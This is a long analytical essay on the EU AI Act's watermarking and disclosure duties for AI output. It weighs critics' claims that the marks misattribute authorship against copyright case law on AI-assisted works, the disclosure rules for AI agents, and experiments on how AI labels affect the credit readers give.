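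Critics can also cite two other phrases in the Act's definition of an AI system, "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives". Autonomy is a demanding concept in moral philosophy. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, a philosophical defence of labelling, defines autonomous agents as those who can freely choose which ends to pursue, and denies that generative AI is one of them. Recital 12 of the Act uses the word in a weaker sense, "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which a system can have without choosing any ends. An objective can likewise be a target that the developer set, such as predicting the next word accurately. The word "actions" still hints at agency, but the definition has to cover everything from chatbots to software that sorts job applications, so it can hardly depend on whether a system has intentions.

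The rest of the Act treats AI systems as products. It places duties on providers and deployers and gives AI no legal personality, so an AI system cannot owe a duty or pay a fine. If the essay lacked a required mark, the authorities would pursue Anthropic. But credit doesn't always follow legal status, so Claude's lack of legal personality cannot alone settle whether marking credits it with the user's work. *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”* (Sarkar, 2023) describes Antoine, an enslaved gardener in Louisiana who worked out how to graft pecan trees and bred a nut with a shell that people could crack by hand. A later owner of the plantation entered the pecans in an 1876 exhibition, where they won an award. The law treated Antoine as property, yet he was a person who plainly deserved the credit.

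The duty's purpose, which is to prevent deception, is better evidence. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the law professor Edwards (2026) argues that Article 50(2) exists to alert people that a text may be artificially generated or manipulated, "not to say who wrote it". She compares the mark to the official record of a car's registered keeper, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove who was driving when an accident happened.

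Downes's word "signature" is partly right, because a text watermark connects a passage to one company's models. But the watermark doesn't establish who wrote the passage, just as matching a bullet to a gun doesn't establish who fired it. A positive test of the essay means, in Anthropic's words, that it "may have been processed by Claude".

The mark also resembles the camera data in a digital photo. In *Go Ahead and Watermark*, the education writer Hargadon (2026) accepts this comparison and draws the opposite conclusion from most critics. The camera sets the exposure, he writes, and he would not mind a mark recording that, because he still decides what to photograph. He considers the mark harmless because it records only whether a machine touched the text, which he thinks is irrelevant to whether there is any thinking in it. He agrees with the critics that AI is a tool, but he does not find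 it insulting to record that someone used one.

### Two senses of "made"

People on both sides of the debate support the second premise, that creative credit requires intention and judgement. Fisher asks readers to imagine discovering that generative AI had produced Jane Austen's *Emma*. Most people would probably value the novel less, because they could no longer admire the thoughts, effort and skill of a person behind it. The technology journalist Moren defends watermarks on similar grounds in *LLMs aren’t writing*. He argues that a language model generates text but does not write, because writing means choosing words with care in order to say something, and a model "cannot care about anything".

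But the second premise, if true, weakens the first. Suppose that making a thing, in the sense that earns credit, requires intention and judgement, and that software has neither. Then someone who calls the essay AI-generated need not mean that Claude made it in that sense. The conclusion follows only if "made" means "produced" in the first premise and "deserves credit for" in the second.

A shop that labels its lace "machine-made" tells buyers that no lacemaker worked the threads by hand. The label is true and doesn't credit the loom with the design, though it leaves out the person who drew the pattern. Buyers may pay less for the lace, and some may wrongly suppose that nobody designed it. The possibility of that mistake is the better basis for a complaint about AI labels, but it concerns what people infer from the words rather than what the words mean.

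The second premise also doesn't specify what the credit is for. Hargadon places nearly all the value in the ideas: "The text is free. The ideas are not." His father read constantly and spoke well but never wrote a book, and Hargadon thinks an AI writing partner might have helped him write one. He concedes that some writers get their ideas by struggling with their sentences, so the ideas and the text are not always separable. The essayist clearly deserves credit for the thesis and for noticing that the shopkeepers were missing. If a reader admires a neat phrase in the sixth paragraph, the essayist's contribution was to recognise that it was good and keep it, which is closer to an editor's judgement than a stylist's.

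### Whether the user supplies everything

The third premise is that the user supplies all the intention and judgement. The camera analogy makes this plausible because a photographer also leaves much to a machine and still gets the credit for the picture.

Fisher rejects the analogy for generative AI. She calls photo editors and computer-graphics software standard examples of tools because they extend what a person does without replacing it. A generative system's output depends far less on the user's actions and far more on patterns in the model. Even a detailed prompt leaves many small decisions to the system, so Fisher concludes that the user has too little control to count as the sole author. For example, the essayist asked for the shopkeepers' side, but Claude may have come up with the baker who depends on passing drivers.

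However, control over detail does not fully settle whose work something is, because street photographers do not control the clouds, the traffic or a passer-by's expression, and few people doubt that the pictures are theirs. The cases also differ in where the details come from. The photographer selects them from a real scene, while Claude composes the baker from patterns in other people's writing.

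Suppose the essayist had given the same thesis and notes to a human ghostwriter and sent back the same criticisms of ten drafts. Most people would say that the ghostwriter wrote the essay, or at least co-wrote it. The essayist's contribution is the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how it could make them the sole author when they use AI but not when they use a ghostwriter.

Critics can reply that the ghostwriter has intentions and Claude has none, so with Claude there is nobody else to credit. That may be true, but the absence of another author doesn't increase the essayist's own contribution. Someone who finds a beautifully shaped pebble doesn't become its sculptor just because nobody else sculpted it. Some features of a work may have no author. Moren makes this point about a model's choice of phrase, which reveals nothing about the writer "because there is no writer".

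Sarkar accepts that AI is a tool, and argues that people should stop calling it a collaborator, a term that more than 2,250 papers on Google Scholar were using by December 2022. With ordinary software, the toolmaker and the user share the creative labour, as a camera manufacturer and a photographer do. But AI systems also depend on people the camera analogy leaves out, those who label the training data, often for very low pay. "By attributing undue agency to machines", Sarkar writes, we take it away from the people whose judgement the machines replay. This is also an argument about misattribution, but here the data labellers are the ones denied credit. If he is right, the label "AI" does hide human work, but the essayist did only part of that work.

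A weaker version of the third premise survives these objections. The user supplied most of the judgement in the essay about the main street, and certainly more than someone who typed one line and took the first result. But the mark credits nobody, so the argument can only conclude that it leaves out the person who contributed most, not that it credits the wrong party. The Commission wants providers to leave that person out, partly to protect users' privacy.

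### Calculators and spellcheckers

The programmer James Padolsey bases his case on equal treatment. In his August post, *Anthropic's Weak Watermarks Appease a Weak Law*, he imagines that early calculators had left a trace in their results. He argues that the thinking behind the AI Act would then have applied to them too, yet people treat a sum from a calculator like a sum done in the head. He says the same of spellcheckers. Gruber (2026) quotes him as saying that becoming suspicious only when a tool can compose a whole sentence places "a moral premium" on difficulty. In a longer extract on Michael Tsai's blog, he comes close to the third premise when he says that substantial rewriting can leave "the ideas, judgment and responsibility with the human".

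The business writer Meyer adds, in *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*, that nobody discloses using a spreadsheet to calculate a rate of return or thinks that spellchecking makes Microsoft the author. Meyer also argues that an engineer who tests a design with simulation software still owns the design, "including the parts the software talked him out of".

The argument fails because these tools differ in a relevant way from a system that writes. Everyone who enters 17 × 24 into a working calculator gets 408, because the input determines the answer. If the essayist gave Claude the same thesis and notes ten times, Claude would write ten different essays, each with material the essayist had not provided. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, begins with the same comparison and similarly answers that generative AI can contribute far more to the result than a calculator does, because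 it can suggest arguments, organise ideas and write entire sections. She adds that most uses fall between spellchecking and ghostwriting.

Padolsey also misstates where the law draws the line. The criterion is whether the system changed what the text says, not how hard the task would have been for a person, which is why translations are exempt.

People sometimes care whether a sum was done in the head or with a calculator. A teacher who sets a mental arithmetic test cares because the test is meant to judge the pupil, while an accountant's client is judging only the answer. The same distinction applies to writing. Readers of an essay on whether to close a street can judge its reasons on their merits, but a magazine that awards a prize for prose style has good reason to ask how the sentences were produced.

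Padolsey's other complaint is stronger. He accuses Anthropic of marking at the level of the model and so discarding "distinctions the law expressly attempted to preserve". That is fair, since Claude watermarks translations that the law exempts, but it is a criticism of one company's method, not of the Act. Edwards defends the method because people continually cut, merge and reformat text, so it seems reasonable to her not to separate fully generated text from text to which Claude contributed. She expects that banning watermarks for anything less than complete generation would reduce the usefulness of Article 50(2) "to nothing".

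Padolsey also has a product that benefits from the dispute. His web app, Declaude, rewrites AI-sounding text as plain prose, and Gruber notes that this would remove the watermark as a side effect. Padolsey's interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and the side effect supports his warning that the mark will be weakest against people who set out to deceive.

### A tool that serves only its user

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objects instead that a watermark is there for somebody other than the user. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, he calls it "patently offensive" that anything other than his own needs should influence text that a tool generates for him. He accepts compromises between speed, cost and quality because all three are in his interest. Downes agrees that an AI tool should be "subject to the wishes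 of the person using the tool", although he doesn't use AI to write.

This objection doesn't depend on who made the text. It would apply to a private answer that only Gruber reads, where credit isn't at issue, and it would still apply if Claude deserved all the credit. It succeeds only if a toolmaker owes loyalty to the user alone, even when the results reach other people. Few tools meet that standard. Cars, for example, must by law carry number plates and exhaust filters, which mainly benefit people other than the driver. Gruber would have to explain why a text generator should be exempt from such rules, or argue that this rule harms the user more than it benefits the public.

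He does argue the second point, claiming that the watermark must sometimes replace the best word with a worse one. The experiments with watermarked prose provide little support for this. Moren questions whether there was a best word to lose, since a model given the same prompt twice will choose different words. He also points out that people have long let computers make decisions for them, as with autocorrect and the automatic processing of phone photographs, and asks why anyone who cares so much about words would let an AI generate them.

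Gruber's case is strongest for private conversations, where the mark protects no reader from deception. But the provider can't know in advance which answers will stay private. The essayist, for instance, kept the first nine drafts in the chat and published the tenth.

Gruber later suspected that Anthropic and Google want watermarks so that they can avoid training future models on AI text. That would give him a better reason to feel that the tool serves someone else's interests, but he was guessing at their motives. Even if he is right, a company can comply with a law and benefit from doing so.

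### Who should disclose the help

Luke Topfer, who edits a website of daily lessons on AI, comes closest to making the full misattribution argument. In *The Invisible Co-signatory* (2026), he explains that the ideas for his opinion columns are his own. He discusses the structure with an AI system, writes a draft, has a group of AI agents criticise it, and then rewrites it. He let Claude write the last paragraph of this column, including the lines "The disclosure was mine to give. They took it", and told his readers so.

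Topfer accepts that the watermark is not a claim of ownership and has no automatic effect on copyright. He objects that a writer can explain what the AI did, while the mark removes that context and remains in the work "with exactly the same shape as a claim of authorship". He also argues that the mark grows with the amount of help a writer accepts, whether or not the writer has given up control. If an essayist asks for ten drafts to get the argument exactly right, each draft is another chance for marked wording to enter the essay.

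His position requires a writer to have some right to decide how readers learn about the help. Fisher supports him here, even though she generally favours labels on social media. She holds that when people adopt AI text as their own, it becomes a genuine part of their expression, and that there is then "no argument for labelling". But her example of adoption is somebody who copies text from ChatGPT and pastes it into a post. If that is enough, a person who posts the text without reading it has the same right not to disclose the help as the careful essayist. Her argument from accuracy also seems to apply in both cases, because an invented citation misleads readers whoever adopts it.

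Letting writers decide whether to disclose AI use also conflicts with the purpose of the rule. People who intend to deceive will not disclose it, so such a system mainly protects readers who were in little danger of being deceived. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026), written for academic publishers, observes that the decision to disclose is "rapidly shifting away from the author", a change that serves the rule's purpose.

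Topfer can still give his own account of the AI's help, and he does. With the mark, he loses the choice to say nothing, and perhaps the chance to speak first. He estimates that most readers discount AI-assisted work whether they learn of the help from a mark or from the writer. If so, his own account would not have protected him much, and his dispute is with those readers as much as with Anthropic.

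### Authors erased twice

Lyn argues that AI companies erase human authors twice: they train models on decades of human writing, much of it without consent or payment, and then mark the work of people who use those models as machine-made. She writes that "a one-line prompt" and months of drafting under a person's direction produce the same fingerprint.

The first erasure is partly a legal question, and so far courts have not clearly supported Lyn's position. She reports that a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026 between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. But the court had held that training on legally acquired books was fair use, and the liability came from downloading and keeping the pirated copies. Also in July 2026, a court in Delhi refused a news agency's request for a temporary order against OpenAI because it took the preliminary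 view that the training was lawful in India. Lyn could still be right that the companies owe those writers something, since the training may be unfair even where it is legal.

Lyn's two claims concern different people, and each weakens the other. If the writers in the training data deserve credit for the "real creative substance" behind a model's output, as she suggests, then the user did not supply all of it. Thousands of unknown writers contributed to the sentence about the baker, and the more credit they deserve for it, the less credit the essayist can claim to have lost. Lyn can consistently hold that both groups receive too little credit, but she cannot also rely on the third premise, that all of it belongs to the user.

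Lyn overstates what the mark shows when she writes that it classifies a text as "AI-generated". Anthropic interprets a detected watermark more weakly, and the term "AI-generated" comes from the Act, the file metadata and the visible labels. Lyn says that readers deserve to know when they might be looking at synthetic media, but she wants a graded account of the human contribution instead of a single tag.

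### When a true mark leads to a false conclusion

Most critics can accept every point about the wording of the Act and still object. Topfer grants that the mark is accurate about the words, but says it "attaches, in the mind of the reader, to the idea". Even an accurate mark can act as a claim of authorship if enough readers take it as one.

This happens often in ordinary speech. If a referee writes only that a job candidate was punctual, the employer will infer that there was nothing better to report, even though the referee wrote something true and never claimed that. Similarly, someone who learns only that AI generated the essay may assume that this is the most important fact about how it was made. They see no trace of the ten rounds of criticism that could correct this impression.

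Bologa describes how the mistake could cause harm. An analyst who is not a native English speaker spends a week on research, builds the argument, checks the evidence and then asks an AI to make the prose sound natural. The model may choose every word of the final version. An employer who finds the watermark could conclude that the analyst did not write the report, and a recruiter could discount a cover letter for the same reason.

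Edwards regards such assumptions as a problem of "societal norms" more than a fault of Anthropic, which has been open about what the mark means. That seems a fair judgement about blame, but it is an incomplete defence of the rule, because lawmakers should consider how people will predictably misread the signals they require. Edwards shares some of this worry, and fears that platforms will one day treat the presence or absence of a mark as evidence that content is deceptive or even untrue.

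She bluntly advises writers not to use Claude at all if a Claude watermark would destroy their reputation. A novelist with a choice of tools can follow this advice easily enough, but the analyst, or someone who thinks well but has difficulty writing, would lose much more by following it.

Another reply is that writers can weaken the mark themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *This is fine* that the more of the AI's detailed choices a writer keeps, the stronger the watermark. Meyer, who grew up in a Spanish-speaking country, already works this way. He asks Claude to find the sentences he has written in Spanish word order, then types every correction himself. He did this before the law applied, to see what had changed, and now says the habit looks like a workaround.

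The strength of the mark therefore depends on how the essayist works. It may disappear if the essayist rewrites the tenth draft by hand, but not if the essayist describes equally thoughtful changes and has Claude write them. Anyone who treats the mark as a measure of the essayist's contribution will get one of these cases wrong.

The chance of such a mistake depends on who can detect the watermark. The published essay needs no visible label if the essayist has properly reviewed its substance and takes responsibility for it, so ordinary readers will probably never learn of the watermark. A magazine editor with access to Anthropic's detector might. The result would correctly indicate that Claude may have processed the essay. If the editor then rejects the essay in the belief that a machine thought it up, the essayist is harmed by the editor's mistaken inference.

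## How much of the work the human directs

Since the nineteenth century, courts have had to decide when a person who uses a machine is the author of its output. Their decisions help to test the premise that the user of an AI system supplies all the intention and judgement, but they don't settle it, because copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The essayist who wants to close the main street to cars has no copyright in that thesis, though readers would still be right to credit them with it.

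### Photographs

In 1882 Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde, and the printing company Burrow-Giles sold copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph has no author because it is a mechanical reproduction of whatever is in front of the lens. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The Court did not decide whether an ordinary snapshot would qualify for copyright.

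People who compare AI to a camera often cite this case, but Sarony won because of what he did in front of the camera. In the lawsuit over a Midjourney image described below, the claimant cites a law review article for the claim that assistants staged the scene and operated the camera. The government correctly replies that the Supreme Court never considered the assistants' part, but under US law a person can be an author by directing others to do the physical work. In *Andrien*, an appeal court later held that a man who assembled a set of maps and gave a printer detailed directions could be the author of the result. The printer only had to carry out the directions mechanically.

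In *Painer* (2011), a case about newspapers that printed an Austrian photographer's portraits of a kidnapped girl, the EU's Court of Justice held that a portrait photograph is protected by copyright if it reflects the photographer's personality through "free and creative choices". The court listed choices the photographer can make before taking the picture, while taking it (framing, angle, atmosphere) and afterwards (developing technique or software), but not effort or the act of pressing the button.

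### A machine named as the author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register US copyright in an image with his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. A federal appeal court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. US copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights can pass to a widow, widower or children, which makes sense only if the author is human. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the appeal court expressly left open how much human direction is enough for copyright when someone uses AI as a tool, because Thaler had claimed none.

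A work can have no author. Other US courts have refused a copyright claim over a wildflower garden, whose form came from nature, and another made on behalf of a monkey.

### 624 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in 2022 with the image generator Midjourney, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four pictures each time, and Allen could pick one and ask for variations on it. He then retouched the picture he chose in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The US Copyright Office refused to register the whole picture as his, and he sued in September 2024.

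Allen argues in a court filing, quoted in Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, that he had "a very high degree of direct creative involvement". Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that he also relies on *Sarony* to argue that using AI is no different from using a camera.

In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a party's filing and not a ruling, the US Copyright Office argues that prompts are like instructions to a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style, the system still decides the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. US courts have treated human customers similarly. They held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software had to do was not an author of the software, and that a builder who supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan was not an author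 of the finished drawings.

The Office also relies on Midjourney's documentation, according to which a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, and anything the user leaves out "will be randomized". In one example on file, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different green owls. Another prompt was for a white bunny with low ears, but several of the resulting bunnies had high ears.

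The Office treats the 624 attempts as further evidence that Allen lacked control. That inference is weak, since a wildlife photographer may take 600 frames to get one good picture without the other 599 counting against them. In a footnote, the Office makes the stronger point that nothing on file shows that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. At each stage he could only accept a complete picture or reject it and try again.

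The same footnote says that the case does not concern models released from early 2025 onwards, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. If an illustrator tells such a model to move the lighthouse to the left and keep everything else, the instruction applies to a picture that already contains the illustrator's earlier decisions. The comparison with a commissioned artist might still hold, but the accept-or-reject argument would not. Even if the Office won, the ruling would therefore have little bearing on how people can work with image models now.

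Allen also relies on a 1951 case about engravings, in which the court remarked that a copyist may adopt a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder and claim copyright in it. Allen says he adopted Midjourney's unexpected results in the same way. The Office replies that the copyist's slip is still the copyist's own expression, and that nobody becomes an author by approving what someone or something else produced. Allen concedes that picking one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

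The two sides disagree less than the number of prompts suggests. The Office accepted that Allen had added "new creative authorship" after Midjourney produced the image. It offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest in a brief statement, but he refused. In an earlier case, the Office registered the text and the arrangement of the pictures in Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual Midjourney images. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI.

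Both sides in Allen's case finished their written arguments early in 2026, and no ruling appears to have become public by early December. If Allen wins, the court may only order the Copyright Office to reconsider his application. In March, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found that neither the Office nor the courts had given clear guidance on how much human contribution is enough for copyright protection.

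### Three logos in Munich

The closest EU ruling is *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*, which Munich's local court (AG München) issued on 13 February 2026. A man had made three logos with generative AI, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own website. The two had already argued about whether AI output could be protected by copyright, and the court suspected that they were suing partly out of academic interest.

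The claimant called AI a powerful tool and compared his repeated revisions to a sculptor checking the statue after each cut. The defendant replied that the claimant was only a customer placing an order, because nobody can predict in detail what the system will produce.

The court applied the EU test of free and creative choices. It accepted that prompting can make someone an author, including when the person revises the output step by step. But the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output, so that the whole counts as the person's own creation. None of the logos passed:

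- **A laptop with a law book floating in front of it.** The claimant had written a two-line request for a "simple but unusual" logo. The court found no creative decision in it.
- **An envelope in front of a building with columns.** The prompt ran to 1,700 characters, but most of it was general ("modern, minimal, and distinctly original"), and it let the system add colours "if you deem them a good fit". The court saw no difference from a written order to a human designer.
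- **A handshake with a ringing bell.** The claimant picked one of four suggestions and then asked for a series of changes. Some corrected the system's mistakes, and others, such as "make the bell look more artistic", left the artistic decision to the system.

The third result is debatable. The claimant had specified that the hand in the suit sleeve should have darker skin and the bare-armed hand lighter skin, to represent diversity. This choice was definite and purposeful, and it is visible in the logo. The court dismissed it as a minor influence on features that the AI had already shaped. "Dominate" is the court's own standard and seems stricter than anything in *Painer*. A higher court could lower it, and other courts don't have to follow a local court's ruling.

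The court's treatment of the word "tool" matters more for the misattribution argument than its decision on the logos. It required the AI model to be used more as an aid than as an independent instrument of creation, and it assessed each logo separately. On this approach, "tool" describes a particular use of a system. The same image generator could be a tool when an architect fixes every line of a façade, but not when the architect asks only for "a nice logo". Critics who start from the claim that AI is a tool are therefore assuming what they need to show.

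Much the same question has long come up in US law. In 1965 the head of the Copyright Office asked whether the computer was merely "an assisting instrument" or whether a machine had conceived and executed the work.

### The user, nobody, or a mixture

Legal scholars and lawyers disagree about whether the user is the author. The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting Allen, who argues partly for equal treatment. Photographers receive copyright even when chance plays a role in the picture, and Allen says the Copyright Office has never demanded such precise control from anyone else. The comparison with photography works for accidents within a picture that someone has largely composed, but it works less well if the person supplied a theme but chance or the model supplied the composition.

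Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argued in *Authors and Machines* (2019) that an author has to both conceive a work and control its execution. If neither the user nor the system's developer does enough of both, they call the output "authorless". This fits output from a one-line prompt well. It is harsher on someone who gives hundreds of precise instructions, because it treats authorship as all-or-nothing even though the person's control comes in degrees.

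A third possibility is that the contributions of person and system cannot be separated. Ankit Sahni took a photograph of a sunset over a building and had AI software render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates points out that it is unclear what he could disclaim, since he took the photograph and chose the style. The building's outline and the swirling paint occupy the same part of the picture, so there is no meaningful way to say what percentage of it is Sahni's.

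However, contributions can be unequal even when they can't be separated. A different photograph would have changed the whole composition of Sahni's picture, while a second run of the software on the same photograph might have changed only the brushwork. This supports giving Sahni most of the credit for the composition, but it doesn't support giving him credit for the brushwork.

### What follows for marking

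Whether a provider has to mark an output depends on what the system did to the input, while copyright depends on which human choices are visible in the result. A mark therefore does not determine whether a work is protected by copyright. If Kashtanova made the comic today with a system that Article 50 covers, the images would need marks, but the arrangement of the pages could still be protected. A machine translation of a nineteenth-century poem needs no mark, but the person who pasted the poem into the system made no creative choices in the translation and would be unlikely to gain a copyright in it.

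Someone may still try to use a mark as evidence that a work has no human author. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Copyright Office learned about Midjourney only because the picture had attracted national media attention. A detectable mark would have raised the question sooner. In Munich, the claimant had to prove his own creative contribution. A person who copies a marked picture could point to the mark and make the picture's maker prove the same.

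This is a real but limited disadvantage for careful users. The mark only prompts people to ask how much of the work the user directed, and the user can answer with evidence of how they worked. Allen could not easily do this because he would not disclose his prompts. He said that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which then seems less impressive.

### Agents that act for someone

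Allen, Sahni and the claimant in Munich each looked at a picture before using it. But an AI agent can send a message, make a purchase or publish an article without its user ever seeing it. The comparison with a camera or a word processor is weakest for such agents, and the Commission's Guidelines contain special rules for them.

Article 50(1) sets out the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Under it, the European Commission expects providers to design agents that disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a tenant has an agent negotiate the rent, the landlord should learn that the messages come from an AI and that it represents the tenant. The same applies if several agents share the task and only one of them writes to the landlord.

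When a provider can't know in advance whom an agent will interact with, as is often the case, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a person. An email might carry an AI label at the top, or the agent might present a digital credential that the recipient can verify. The agent should also remind its own user that it is an AI at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. If a tenant properly reviews an agent's draft to a landlord and sends it personally, no AI notice is required because the landlord is dealing with the tenant.

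The requirement to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The Guidelines are not binding, so a court might not enforce the addition. It is still striking, because the mark on a chatbot's text doesn't identify the user, whereas an agent, which may need far less direction, should disclose who sent it. The Commission's reason is accountability for what the agent does, not credit.

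People also use the Commission's phrase "on behalf of" to describe how a lawyer or an estate agent acts for a client, but not how a carpenter's hammer works. The phrase therefore fits a description of AI as an agent better than one of AI as a tool, although the duty to disclose still falls on the provider.

The marking duty in Article 50(2) applies to AI agents as it does to other AI systems. If an agent writes a message to a landlord, the message needs a mark, but the web requests and browser actions behind it do not.

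### Likes and shares

Eight months before the Guidelines appeared, Alan Chan, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, argued for a much wider duty in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (2025). Chan wanted providers to mark agents' web requests and browser actions, including those that like or share a post.

He begins with the wording of the Act. Article 50(2) applies to systems that generate audio, images, video or text, but it requires providers to mark "the outputs" of those systems. The Act's definition of an AI system counts "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" as outputs, and buying something or liking a post fits that description. Agents also often issue their actions as text.

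His second reason is that people partly judge what is popular or acceptable by what others seem to like. Traders' rush to buy shares in the retailer GameStop, for example, depended on how popular the share appeared. If agents produce the likes, people may mistake those likes for the opinions of a crowd. Marks would let platforms measure and filter such activity and enforce their own rules. A provider could also add its own identifier and a pseudonymous tag for the user, so that a platform could report abuse without learning the user's name.

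Marking a web request could be as simple as adding the line "AI_generated: True", with a digital signature to show who added it and whether anyone has changed it. Chan admits that this is fragile. A user who can edit the request can delete the line, and the action will still work. A platform may receive the mark and never show it to anyone. Watermarks offer little help because web requests are short and must follow an exact format. Once most online activity comes from AI, people will also learn very little from knowing that an agent was involved, so Chan would then rather know whose agent it was.

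The Commission decided against marking these actions. Its reading has the advantage of a clear limit, whereas Chan concedes that on his own reading anything a system generates is an output, even the word probabilities that no user sees. But the Commission excludes web requests because people are not meant to perceive them directly, and that reasoning applies poorly to likes. Users don't see the request that carries a like, but they do see the post's like count go up, which may be the only reason for sending the request. Under the Commission's reading, a paragraph of praise that an agent writes under a politician's post needs a mark, but likes that it arranges from a thousand accounts do not.

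Chan also worries about misattribution, but in the opposite direction from the critics. An unmarked "like" from an AI agent is taken as a person's judgement, when perhaps nobody made one.

### Three cases

Suppose an illustrator spends an afternoon making a picture of a harbour with a system that can edit images step by step. The illustrator decides where the lighthouse and each boat go, changes noon to dusk, and has the system redraw the water nine times without changing the rest. A second person types "harbour at dusk" and takes the first result. A third has told an agent to write and publish an article on their sailing website every day, and by day 90 has not read one for weeks.

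| | Steered image | One-line prompt | Daily agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The person fixes the layout, the light and the main objects | The person names a subject and a time of day | The person sets a topic and a schedule |
| Foreseeability | Most of the final picture is predictable before the last step | Some harbour or other | The owner can't say what tomorrow's article will argue |
| Selection | The person rejects many versions and many details | The person takes the first result | The system publishes without the owner seeing the text |
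| Copyright for the person | Arguable | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Mark | Required | Required | Required |

The word "tool" describes the system well for the composition, because the illustrator chose where the boats would go. It fits less well for the texture of the water, where the illustrator could only recognise a good version when it appeared. A court that followed the Munich ruling would have to decide whether the composition dominates the picture, while one that followed *Painer* alone might not require the composition to dominate.

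The second person also uses a tool, but to get a picture rather than make one. This is much like searching a photo library for "harbour at dusk", which doesn't make the searcher the photographer. Choosing the best of four results would add a little to the person's contribution, though the Munich court held that selection alone is not enough.

Foresight and selection can partly replace each other. A street photographer can't predict a passer-by's expression but sees it in the picture before publishing it. The owner of the sailing site neither predicted the article on day 90 nor looked at it. The owner wanted to fill the website, and the agent is still a tool for that, but it isn't the owner's tool for saying what the article says, because the owner had nothing in mind to say.

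An owner who gives an AI agent a detailed structure, a distinctive voice and a plan for each article might deserve credit for those features wherever they appear, even without reading the articles. Providing only a topic and a schedule falls far short of that. The Munich court accepted that sufficiently individual settings, chosen before the system runs, can count as creative influence. The artist Sol LeWitt similarly wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out, and museums present the drawings as his.

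None of this makes the agent the author of the daily articles. Even if it chooses the subject, the argument and every word, the articles may have no author, like the wildflower garden. A lack of human direction cannot settle whether a system could ever deserve credit.

Unlike credit, responsibility does not shrink as the human directs less of the work. The European Commission treats someone as a deployer if they decide to use a system and for what purposes, even if they have no technical control over how it operates. The owner of the sailing site is therefore as much a deployer on day 90 as on day one. Because nobody reviews the articles, any that inform the public on a matter of public interest need a visible label as well as a mark. If the agent writes that the harbour's new breakwater is unsafe, the port authority can still take the matter up with the owner, who may never have held that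 opinion.

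## What readers conclude from an AI label

Experiments can test the critics' best remaining complaint, that an accurate label can lead readers to a false conclusion. If the misattribution argument is right, people who learn that a work is AI-generated should give less credit to the person behind it.

Studies of AI labels measure three different effects, which are easy to confuse:

- **Credit:** how much people think the human contributed or deserves.
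- **Quality:** how good they think the work is.
- **Belief:** whether they accept what the work says or shows.

Someone who learns that AI wrote a flu bulletin might find it clear and believe every figure, yet give no credit to the health official who published it. Only a loss of credit directly supports the misattribution argument, not a lower opinion of the bulletin's clarity or accuracy.

### ImageBrush and SARA

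Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran the first direct test in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* They started from *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. Christie's called it "not the product of a human mind", although a Paris art collective had selected, printed and marketed it.

In the first study, 127 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read about an artwork made with an AI called ELIZA, then rated how responsible ELIZA and the people involved were on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw ELIZA as more humanlike rated its responsibility at 4.75 on average, against 3.03 among the others. They also gave more responsibility to the programmer and to the people whose photos the AI used, but no less to the artist. These are correlations, so they don't show that seeing ELIZA as humanlike caused the higher ratings.

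The second study randomly assigned 320 people to one of two stories about an artist called Alice, who adds ghosts to news pictures.

| | Tool version | Agent version |
|---|---|---|
| The system | ImageBrush, which "executes simple commands" | SARA, which "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" |
| Who decides how to make the ghost | Alice | SARA |
| Who picks the final picture | Casey, a curator | Casey, a curator |

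Participants then rated responsibility and divided $400,000 among the four human parties. In some versions the money was the price of the picture, and in others it was a fine for breaching copyright. Participants assigned Alice less responsibility and a smaller share of the money in the agent version. The test statistics imply drops of roughly 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations. The programmer was assigned more of both, and participants rated SARA more responsible than ImageBrush. The pattern was the same for the sale and the fine, so the agent description reduced both the credit and the blame Alice received. Even in the agent version, she ranked first among the humans.

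This supports the critics less strongly than it appears to, because the two stories differ in more than their wording. Alice collects the images and builds the ghost in one, and SARA does so in the other. Participants may have given Alice less money because she did less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI's agent-like behaviour from that of the humanlike language. A test of the misattribution argument would have to keep the events the same and change only the words. Neither story labelled the picture "AI-generated".

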